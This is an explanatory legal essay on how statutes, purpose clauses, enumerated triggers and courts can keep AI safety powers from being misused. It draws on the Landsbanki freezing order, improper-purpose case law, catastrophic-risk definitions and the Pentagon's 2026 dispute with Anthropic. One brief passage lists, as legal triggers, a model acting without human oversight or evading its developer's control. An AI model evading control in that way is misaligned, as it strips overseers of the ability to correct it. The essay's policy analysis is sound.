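# How law can stop AI safety powers from being used for other purposes

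## What it means to repurpose a safety power, and how law tries to prevent it

An AI safety power is a legal power over AI developers or their models that exists to prevent serious harm. Such powers let officials halt a model, inspect it, demand accident reports or set conditions on its release. Officials repurpose a power when they use it, or the information it brings them, for some other end, such as punishing a company that has quarrelled with the government. Lawmakers can tie a power to its purpose in several ways, most of which are older than AI and come from data protection, intelligence oversight and emergency law. However, wording tight enough to prevent misuse may also leave officials without authority over a danger nobody foresaw.

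### The Landsbanki freezing order

Repurposing a safety power can be legal, as a British case from the 2008 financial crisis shows. On 7 October 2008 the Icelandic government took over Landsbanki, one of Iceland's largest banks, which had many British customers, including local councils. The next day the British government froze nearly $4 billion of the bank's assets in the United Kingdom, according to JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008). It used the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, which Parliament had passed three months after the September 11 attacks.

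Section 4 of that Act sets two conditions for a freezing order. First, the Treasury must reasonably believe that someone has taken, or is likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)" or action that threatens the life or property of British nationals or residents. Second, whoever takes the action must be a foreign government or a resident of a foreign country. No link with terrorism is necessary. The political blog Lib Dem Voice noted in *First they came for the Icelanders* that the word does not appear in the part of the Act on freezing orders, and suggested moving the power into a Finance Act. An Icelandic bank that has stopped paying British savers easily meets the economic condition.

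The broad wording let ministers act quickly. Two ministers signed the UK Treasury's *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* at 10.00 am, it took effect at 10.10, and Parliament received it at noon. Its opening recital repeats the economic condition from section 4 almost word for word and does not identify the harmful action. The order covered Landsbanki's own funds and funds relating to the bank held by the Central Bank of Iceland, the Icelandic financial regulator, the bank's receivership committee and the Government of Iceland. Anyone who dealt with the frozen funds risked up to two years in prison. The targets could get written reasons only by asking for them in writing.

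Icelanders took the order as an accusation. In March 2009 campaigners sent the British Parliament a petition with 83,300 signatures, equal to about a quarter of Iceland's population, and published photographs of Icelanders under the heading "I am not a terrorist".

Whether the Treasury had repurposed the power depends on where one looks for its purpose. The Act's short title and date both point to terrorism, but its long title lists the freezing of assets as a separate matter, and the economic condition comes from a 1964 statute on emergency powers. The Treasury has since used the same section in a murder case. *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018* froze the assets of the two men whom a public inquiry had found responsible for fatally poisoning the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko, and it rested on the threat to life. On the text alone, the Treasury probably stayed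 within what Parliament had granted. The Icelanders' complaint was about what the public had understood Parliament to be granting, which a court cannot easily enforce.

### AI safety powers in late 2026

Most of the AI safety powers enacted in the United States are powers to demand information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them.) New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

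Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A few days before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by US federal agencies, as Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 with six sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bipartisan bill from the same week would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill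 switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' consent. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The seventh, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Ministers have not settled on a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

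The first gap on the committee's list is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined, which directly affects the seventh gap. If Parliament creates a power to stop before it defines the harm, officials will have to define it themselves, case by case, while dealing with a particular company.

### Four routes by which a power drifts

*Broad reading*, the route closest to the Landsbanki case, is when officials keep to the statute but give one of its words a wide meaning. In AI law, the word most open to this is "safety". The British government has taken AI safety to mean the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, and Rough (2026), in the Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, adds that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. An official with a power to act "for AI safety" in that sense could, without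 twisting the language, take action against a model that libels a minister or one that puts illustrators out of work. Recent American laws and bills use a narrower term, catastrophic risk, which they tie to a number of casualties or an amount of damage.

In the second route, *information reuse*, officials exercise the power properly and then use what they learned for another purpose. Lawyers call any use of information beyond the one that justified collecting it a secondary use. Under the Landsbanki order, the Treasury could demand documents only where it reasonably needed them to find out whether someone had committed an offence under the order. Once it held them, it could pass them to anyone in the service of the British government, or to others in order to help the government of any country. Unlike the collection rule, which specified a purpose, the disclosure rule was mostly a long list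 of permitted recipients.

Safety reports from AI developers are also tempting to repurpose, since they may describe security weaknesses, unreleased products or the model's dealings with individual users. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive such reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill. Those officials also enforce consumer protection law. Suppose one of them learns from an incident report that a company misled its customers about a dangerous fault. Many people would want that official to sue. But a company that expects its disclosures to lead to lawsuits has reason to write less down and to read its reporting duty narrowly. The case for restricting reuse depends largely on how much candour the government would lose this way, which is an empirical question.

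*Switching* means acting under a different statute with looser conditions than the safety statute. A government that cannot show a catastrophic risk may still be able to hurt a developer through procurement rules or export controls. Each condition that Congress or Parliament adds to the safety statute makes switching more attractive.

Laws made for other purposes can also be used for safety. Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, thought the minister was overstating the case, because training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to civil suits from the material's owners, which falls well short of a ban. Even so, the minister was using copyright law as a reason not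 to legislate on dangerous AI. A safety policy that relies on copyright stops working once rights holders license their material to developers.

The last route is *amendment*, in which the legislature widens the power's purpose or lets a minister widen it by regulation. This is lawful by definition and happens in the open. A democratic legislature may change its mind, and there is a fair case that amendment is the proper way to meet a new danger rather than an abuse. But a developer that handed over its records under a narrow statute cannot take them back when a later one permits more uses.

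Drafters can at least limit what officials can change on their own. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, by rule, the thresholds of computing power and money above which the Act applies. Raising a threshold would exempt some developers, but only Congress could extend the Act to smaller companies.

### The devices

Seven devices recur in the statutes and bills. Each answers some of the routes better than others.

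| Device | What it does | Route it mainly obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | States the end for which officials may use the power | Broad reading |
| Enumerated trigger | Gives a closed list of facts, at least one of which must exist before officials may act | Broad reading |
| Exclusivity clause | Makes one statute the only lawful route to a given kind of action | Switching |
| Limits on reusing and sharing information | Forbid particular uses or recipients of what officials collect | Information reuse |
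| Exclusion of speech-based criteria | Bars legal tests that turn on what a model's output says or which view it expresses | Broad reading |
| Reporting on each use | Obliges officials to disclose when and why they used the power | Any route, after the event |
| Right to sue | Lets an affected person bring the official act before a court | Any route that breaks a legal limit |

Under a purpose clause, whether an act is lawful depends on what officials were trying to achieve, so a challenger may have to prove pretext, meaning that the officials' stated reason was not their real one. A use restriction forbids a particular use whatever the motive. If a statute bars the tax authority from receiving incident reports, for example, no one has to prove why it wanted them.

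The trigger in section 4 of the 2001 Act was wide enough to cover most foreign conduct that caused economic harm. A trigger confined to terrorism would have blocked the Landsbanki order, and the Treasury would then have needed another legal authority within hours of the bank's collapse. Disclosure worked as Parliament intended but did not stop the order, because disclosure helps only if the people who read the report object to what they find. Members had the order two hours after ministers signed it, and both Houses approved it twenty days later.

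None of the seven binds the legislature that enacted it. The only firm legal barriers to amendment are those that an ordinary statute cannot remove, such as a constitutional right.

### Why a sunset clause does a different job

Legislators who distrust a new power often turn first to a sunset clause, which ends the power on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. The clause does not restrict what officials do with the power in the meantime.

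Under the 2001 Act, a freezing order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after two years in any event. The Treasury revoked the Landsbanki order in June 2009, about eight months after making it. These time limits could shorten the freeze, but they did not affect whether a failed bank was a proper target, and Landsbanki lost access to the assets at 10.10 on the first morning. Parliament also set a time limit on the most contested power in the Act, the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects, which would expire after 15 months unless renewed. It set no such limit on the freezing power in section 4, so the Treasury could still use it in 2018.

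The current AI proposals contain time limits too, which can also easily be mistaken for limits on what a power may be used for. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 days, but the power to issue them would remain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier, longer draft, published by the bill's lead sponsors in June 2026, that would override state laws on AI development for three years. That time limit sets when states would regain their authority, but doesn't restrict how federal officials may use theirs.

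A sunset clause affects a power's purpose only indirectly, by forcing a vote on whether to renew it. Before the vote, legislators can demand an account of how officials have used the power and refuse renewal if they dislike the answer. But the vote is also a convenient opportunity to widen the power, especially soon after an incident. There are good reasons to make Congress or Parliament review these powers every few years, because AI changes so fast, but an expiry date three years away does not protect a developer that fears retaliation next month.

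## Stated purposes and the legal test for improper purpose

Judges mostly use a purpose clause to choose between possible meanings of a statute's other sections, and the clause seldom forbids anything on its own. A separate, older doctrine makes it unlawful for officials to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. European and American courts both apply versions of this doctrine, but they differ on how much bad motive makes an act unlawful and on how readily they accept an official's account of her own reasons.

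### What a purpose clause does in court

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes the modest role of purpose clauses in guiding how courts and officials interpret and enforce a statute's substantive rules. It uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" doesn't make clear whether the rule covers a bicycle. A bicycle is probably fine if the rule exists to keep the air clean, but perhaps not if it exists to protect pedestrians.

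Suppose an AI statute begins by stating that its purpose is to prevent catastrophic risk, and a later section lets a minister halt any model that "endangers public safety". If the minister halted a model for spreading false rumours about a politician, its developer could cite the purpose clause to argue that endangering public safety means something closer to risking mass casualties. If the section instead let the minister halt any model "where she considers it desirable", there would be no ambiguity for the developer to use the purpose clause to resolve. Judges are generally unwilling to let a preamble override clear text, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that the recitals at the start of an EU law, of which the AI Act has 180, have no binding force of their own.

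A broadly worded law can be applied beyond its purpose, even when that purpose is well known. A congressman who helped to write the US *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* of 1998 said its drafters had aimed one provision at "black boxes", physical devices for pirating films and television. But the text covered any "technology, product, service, device", and courts applied it to free software and to web links to such software.

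A purpose clause has more force when drafters attach it to a particular decision. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on frontier AI, worried that a regulator with power to update a law on extreme risks might extend it to ordinary chatbots. They suggested a clause allowing updates to cover "only" the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. A court could enforce that clause against the regulator because "only" turns the statement of purpose into a limit on the regulator's power.

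### Using a power for the wrong purpose

French administrative law calls the improper use of a power *détournement de pouvoir*, literally a diversion of power. One of the founding cases concerned a safety power. In the 1870s France created a state monopoly on matches and had to compensate the owners of existing factories. To save money, the finance minister had a prefect close Mr Pariset's match factory under the rules on dangerous and unhealthy premises. In 1875 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the closure. Match factories were dangerous, but the prefect had used his safety power to save the state money.

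EU law adopted the idea, and Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists "misuse of powers" among the grounds on which the EU's courts can annul an official act. The Court of Justice finds misuse where objective and consistent evidence shows that an act's sole or main purpose differed from the stated one, or was to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe. A company could challenge a European Commission decision to restrict its model under the AI Act as a misuse of powers, although claimants seldom succeed on this ground.

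English judges reached a similar position in three well-known cases. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers near London complained about the price a marketing board paid them. The minister refused to refer their complaint to a statutory committee, partly because a finding in their favour would have embarrassed him. The statute appeared to leave the choice entirely to him, but the House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy of the Act, which judges would determine by reading the Act as a whole. The minister then referred the complaint, the committee sided with the farmers, and he declined to follow its advice. A claimant who proves improper purpose usually gets a fresh decision, but the decision-maker may reach the same result again for proper reasons.

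In *Congreve v Home Office* (1976), thousands of people had renewed their television licences early to avoid a price rise from £12 to £18, and the Home Office threatened to revoke the licences unless they paid the difference. It had the power to revoke a licence, but the Court of Appeal held that it could not use that power to extract money that Parliament had not authorised it to demand. The same reasoning would apply to a regulator that threatened to halt a model unless its developer gave the government a discount.

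In *Porter v Magill* (2001), leaders of Westminster City Council sold council homes in marginal wards because they expected the buyers to vote Conservative. The House of Lords ruled that the policy was unlawful and held two of the leaders liable for more than £26 million. The judges accepted that politicians may hope a good policy will win them votes. But these leaders chose which homes to sell in order to gain an electoral advantage, and Parliament had not granted the power to sell homes for that purpose.

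### Article 18 and the predominant purpose

European human rights law has the most fully developed test of this kind. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict many rights for listed reasons, such as public safety or the prevention of crime. Under Article 18, those restrictions "shall not be applied for any purpose other than those" for which the Convention prescribes them. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the drafters had totalitarianism in mind and feared that governments would suppress freedoms through small measures, each with a respectable pretext.

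For decades the court found no violation of the article. It found the first in 2004, in the case of Vladimir Gusinskiy, a Russian media owner whom the authorities had jailed to make him sell his company. His evidence was unusually good because he had a written agreement, endorsed by a minister, to drop the charges in exchange for the sale. When the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovskiy made a similar claim without such a document, the court demanded "incontrovertible and direct proof" and rejected his complaint.

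In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights reorganised this case law and set out a sequence of questions. Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, had been in custody on criminal charges since May 2013. He alleged that the new government was using his detention to keep him out of politics and to extract information.

1. Does the case concern a right that the Convention allows governments to restrict? Article 18 applies only alongside such a right, so it adds nothing to the absolute ban on torture.
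2. Is the alleged improper purpose a fundamental aspect of the case? If not, the court does not examine it separately.
3. Did the authorities have an improper purpose at all? The court applies its usual standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but accepts circumstantial evidence and may draw inferences when a government withholds material that only it holds.
4. If they had both a proper and an improper purpose, which was predominant? A restriction violates Article 18 if it was "chiefly meant" for the improper one.
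5. If the restriction lasted for some time, did the proper purpose remain the main one throughout?

The fourth step was a compromise. The judges reasoned that if any improper purpose were enough, a government that offered two justifications and lost on one would automatically violate Article 18, but that if any proper purpose were a complete defence, the article would have no independent effect. The court also considers how reprehensible the improper purpose was, which is slightly odd because a disgraceful purpose may have had little influence on the decision.

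Merabishvili failed on his first allegation. Georgian courts had released many of his former colleagues on bail, which suggested that judges were not simply following political orders. He succeeded on the second. He said guards had secretly taken him from his cell in the early hours of 14 December 2013 to see the chief prosecutor, who offered to free him in return for information about a former president's bank accounts and another politician's death. The government denied that the meeting took place and claimed that the prison's video footage had been deleted automatically after 24 hours, although footage from traffic cameras was still available twenty days later. The court believed Merabishvili. It also found that the original reasons for detaining him had weakened by December, and concluded that extracting information had become the main purpose of his detention.

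An order halting an AI model is also a restriction that continues over time. A regulator might properly halt a model because of a dangerous fault and then, after the developer has fixed it, keep the order in force to win an unrelated concession. A court that looked only at the regulator's reasons on the first day would miss the change of purpose. Companies can bring Article 18 complaints too. The oil company Yukos brought one over the tax proceedings that ruined it, but lost for lack of proof.

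Successful complaints are very rare. A Council of Europe factsheet of November 2024 counted 27 cases with an Article 18 violation among more than 26,000 in which the court had found a violation of any kind, or about one in a thousand. The figure is low partly because applicants seldom invoke the article, so it does not measure how often governments act for improper purposes. The updates to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 18* page include a later case, *Sytnyk v. Ukraine* (2025), in which the court inferred from the combined circumstances that a prosecution nominally about corruption was chiefly a personal attack on the defendant.

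Governments that lose these cases don't always comply. The Council of Europe has brought only two infringement proceedings against a state for ignoring a judgment, and both concerned Article 18. One led to the release of the Azerbaijani politician Ilgar Mammadov. The other concerned Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and human rights defender. He was still in prison in early 2025, more than five years after the court first ruled in his favour (Strasbourg Observers, 2025).

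### Pretext in American courts

American courts start from a stronger presumption in the government's favour, called the presumption of regularity. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains that judges ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about its procedure, records and reasons. A challenger normally has to argue from the file the agency provides. To get testimony or internal emails, she must first make a strong showing of bad faith, which is hard to do without that evidence.

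*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was an exception. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found that the only reason he gave was contrived, because it did not match what had happened, and sent the matter back. The administration soon dropped the question. The Court did not decide what the real reason was, and it said that an agency may have unstated political reasons as well as its stated one.

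A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Court had upheld restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, although the president had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The statute required the president only to find that the travellers' entry would be detrimental to the national interest. Five justices declined to strike the policy down because it had a plausible security justification independent of religious hostility. A government defending an order against an AI developer would present it as a security case like *Hawaii*.

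The U.S. Supreme Court was less trusting in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The law allows dismissal only "for cause". The Court voted five to four not to let the dismissal take effect during the litigation. Chief Justice Roberts warned that under a weak standard any past misstep could become a "ready pretext", and repeated a line from the census case that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

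How far this goes is disputed. Just Security, a legal journal that has been critical of the administration, favors a broad reading in *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"*, under which judges may now examine a president's motives. On a narrower reading, they may only check whether the alleged misconduct is serious enough to count as cause. The narrower reading looks safer because the Court decided the case on a different ground, that Cook had received no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them.

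Lower courts had already become more sceptical. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted over 35 cases as of September 2025 in which judges expressed distrust of the government's information, and over 60 by late November. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* put the total at 90 by March 2026. In one of these cases, a judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the watchdog group Media Matters as apparent retaliation for the group's criticism of Elon Musk's platform X. An AI developer might fear similar retaliation. Retaliation for protected speech violates the First Amendment, which was also central to a 2026 ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the US government.

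The 90 cases are examples, with no figure for how many suits ended without such criticism. Appeals courts also reversed rulings against the administration at least 11 times in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appellate court rejections in Trump cases highlight mounting tension in the judiciary*, and the Supreme Court has often granted the administration temporary relief. Some experienced lawyers want the presumption to survive, including Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department and sees an urgent need to protect it, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). AI safety provides a practical argument for his view, because an agency that must prove its good faith before every emergency order will act more slowly.

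### A dangerous model made by a political opponent

An order given purely out of malice is easy to judge in law, though the malice may be hard to prove. Cases are harder when the official has two motives. Suppose a statute lets an official halt a model that poses a serious risk, and government testers find that a new model gives some useful help to people attacking water companies' computer systems. The developer's founder is the opposition party's largest donor. The official is worried about the water companies and also glad of the chance to hurt the donor, and she halts the model.

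Courts could apply three tests. Under an "any improper purpose" test, the order is unlawful if hostility played a real part in it. Some English judges have come close to this by asking whether an improper purpose materially influenced the decision. Under a "but for" test, the order is unlawful only if the official would not have made it without the hostility. American courts use a version of this in retaliation cases. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), once a public employee shows that his protected speech was a motivating factor, the government can still win by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. The third is the predominant purpose test from *Merabishvili*.

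To see where the tests give different results, suppose the official halts a model whenever her reasons to halt it add up to at least 10 points.

| Weight of danger | Weight of hostility | Any improper purpose | But for | Predominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 8 | 3 | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| 11 | 20 | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |

With danger at 12, the official would have halted anyone's model, and her decision fails only the strictest test, because she enjoyed making it. With danger at 8, safety is her main concern, but the danger is below the level at which she usually halts a model, and her dislike of the donor makes up the difference. She would have given a neutral developer with the same test results a warning. In the last row she acts mainly out of spite, but the danger alone would have been enough for her to halt the model.

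For a power to halt models, the "but for" test seems the best of the three. It protects a developer from treatment that others would not receive, and it lets an order against a dangerous model stand even if the official who made it was spiteful. It also has the court look at how the official treated similar models, and evidence of that may exist. But there are few frontier developers, so there may be no similar model to compare. The government should therefore have to prove that it would have acted anyway, as in *Mt. Healthy*, since it holds the model's test results. Courts can also soften the stricter tests by leaving an order in force briefly while a different official decides afresh.

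The statute's wording affects how strict the test is. After the September 11 attacks, Congress relaxed the test in US surveillance law from a "primary" purpose to a "significant" purpose, so a permitted purpose no longer had to be the main one.

### Clean records and objective conditions

All of these tests depend on evidence of motive, so officials who learn not to create any are harder to catch. Just Security concedes that federal officials used to be careful to keep improper motives out of the public record. Many of the recent challengers won because senior figures had announced their real aims in public while agencies gave blander reasons in court. In one case, the government told a judge that mass layoffs at the Department of Education were meant to improve efficiency, after officials had openly said they wanted to close the department.

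In AI regulation, it is especially easy for an official with an improper purpose to produce a clean record. Testers can find some worrying behaviour in almost any frontier model, so an official who wants to act against a particular company only has to order enough tests and cite the worst result. Justice Kavanaugh raised the same problem at the hearing in *Cook*, worrying about giving presidents an incentive to "search and destroy and find something".

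The best response is to make the power depend on facts that a court can check without establishing anyone's motive. In 2025 a federal judge found President Trump's grounds for sending National Guard troops to Portland "simply untethered to the facts". The statute allowed him to take command of the troops only in listed circumstances, such as a rebellion, and the judge could compare that list with what was happening in the city. Courts can check procedure in the same way. Cook kept her job for the time being because the president had not given her a hearing, which was much easier to establish than his motive. Even in *Merabishvili*, the finding about purpose relied partly on the fact that the grounds for detention had weakened.

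Objective conditions do not prevent an official from using a power for an improper purpose when they are actually met. Khodorkovskiy's later complaint failed partly because the court thought the charges against him had a "healthy core", whatever else the Russian authorities wanted. Likewise, if five models meet the legal condition for a halt, the official can still halt only her opponent's. A legislature could require her to halt all five, but then she could not spare the four that she had good reason to leave alone.

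## Enumerated triggers and closed definitions

An enumerated trigger lets judges rule without establishing an official's motive, but only if its closed list of facts is precisely worded. A vague word in one part of the trigger can undo the precision of the other parts.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a law lets a fire officer clear a building if she finds, after inspecting it, that a fire is likely to kill someone there within a week. This condition has six parts. The *kind of harm* is death, and the *size of harm* is at least one person. The *causal route* is fire, so contaminated water would not justify clearing the building under this law. The words "likely" and "within a week" set the *probability and imminence*. The law also specifies *who must make the finding* (a fire officer) and *on what evidence* (an inspection).

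Each part prevents a different misuse. If the law didn't specify how the danger must arise, the officer could clear a building because a political meeting there might end in a deadly fight. Without the inspection requirement, she could act on a tip from a landlord who wants his tenants out. If the mayor made the finding instead, he might have his own reasons to want the building empty.

Courts usually ask whether an official had enough evidence for her finding, and seldom decide for themselves whether a building is dangerous. How much evidence she needs depends on what the law requires her to find. She needs a good deal to show that a fire will probably kill someone within a week, but almost none to show that a building "may affect public safety".

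### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. Both require a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to cause, in a single incident, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also come about by one of three routes:

- The model helps someone to make or release a weapon capable of mass harm.
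- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The first route is wider in the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53 covers only "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and covers any help that is not publicly available. If criminals directed a model to write malware and used the malware to black out a city, the federal definition would probably cover the attack, but California's probably would not, because people were in charge throughout.

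Both definitions exclude information available elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. A California official who objected to the federal government's lawful use of a frontier model in a weapon therefore could not classify that use as a catastrophic risk.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either simply because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't list the ways the harm must come about. Recital 110, which helps judges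 interpret the definition, gives examples such as effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

Some invented cases show how far each definition reaches.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a novice unpublished, expert-level help in making a virus that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct a model to write new malware that does $2 billion of damage to a power grid | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
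| A popular model gives bad medical advice that kills 200 people, one at a time, over a year | No | No | Arguably |
| A model spreads false stories about candidates before an election | No | No | Arguably |
| A developer refuses to let an army use its model for surveillance | No | No | No |

The EU AI Act has the widest of the three definitions, and it is the only one of these laws under which officials can already take a model off the market. SB 53 gives officials no power to halt anything, and its definition mainly determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn where it considers this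 "necessary and appropriate", but that condition adds little to the limits set by the definition.

In practice the Commission has a narrower focus. The voluntary code of practice that it approved in 2025 concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that has signed the code has a fair idea of what the Commission will ask about. However, the code does not amend Article 3(65), so a future Commission could still rely on the full definition.

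The broad definition also has a safety advantage. It covers two hundred deaths from bad medical advice, a serious harm that neither American definition covers because the deaths do not happen in a single incident. People who think closed triggers are too rigid for AI can point to cases like this. In the election example, however, officials could misuse the broad definition, since those who judge whether a story is false may work for one of the candidates.

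The American definitions are much more precise about the size of harm than about its probability. One model might have a 1 in 20 chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one that kills a million. The expected numbers of deaths are three and ten respectively. Both incidents would exceed the threshold of 50, so whether either model presents a catastrophic risk depends on the meaning of "material", which neither definition explains. An official who wanted to act against a particular developer could not invent a new kind of harm, but she could treat a remote chance of a listed one as material.

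Imminence has a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act reserves its emergency power for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" describe the risk, and a risk can be present today even if the incident is years away. A model that might help someone build a weapon in 2030 arguably qualifies now. A stricter definition would require the incident itself to be likely within a stated number of days.

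### How the wiretap list grew

Congress can add to a closed list at any time. In 1968 it allowed federal investigators to listen in on private conversations only when investigating a crime on a list, now in section 2516 of title 18 of the US Code. The original list had seven paragraphs and covered between two and three dozen crimes, including espionage, kidnapping, bribery and drug dealing. The exact number depends on how one counts references to whole chapters of the criminal code. Today the list has twenty paragraphs and covers well over a hundred crimes.

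Congress added crimes to the list in response to the concerns of the time. After the September 11 attacks, it added several terrorism offences and computer fraud. It added criminal breaches of competition law in 2006 and the theft of medical products in 2012. Each addition is easy to defend on its own, and few legislators want to argue against wiretapping terrorists. Removing a crime wins no votes, and Congress has hardly ever done it.

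The largest expansion bypassed the list. In 1986 Congress extended the wiretap law to electronic communications such as email and allowed their interception in investigations of any federal felony. The list still applies to telephone calls and spoken conversations, but it lost much of its importance because people started writing to each other electronically. An AI law that defines its triggers around today's frontier models could similarly lose force as the technology changes.

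But the length of the list overstates how much practice has changed. Drug offences were on it from the start and have long been the most common reason for wiretaps. A judge must still find probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a particular listed crime, and must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. The list also protects people at any given moment, because investigators who want to wiretap a telephone over an unlisted crime must first persuade Congress to add it.

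### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two courts judged the same dispute under two statutes with different definitions. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models developed by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it must permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

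On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

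On 3 March Hegseth signed findings under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service broke into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, as Lawfare recounts. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may" interfere with a system, but they differ on who that person can be and what counts as interference.

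| Part of the trigger | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
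| Size of harm | None stated | None stated |
| Alternatives | "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" | The same words |

Both statutes also require the Secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security. Section 3252 requires him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Section 4713 gives the supplier a right to notice and a chance to respond before the finding, although an urgent national security interest can delay both.

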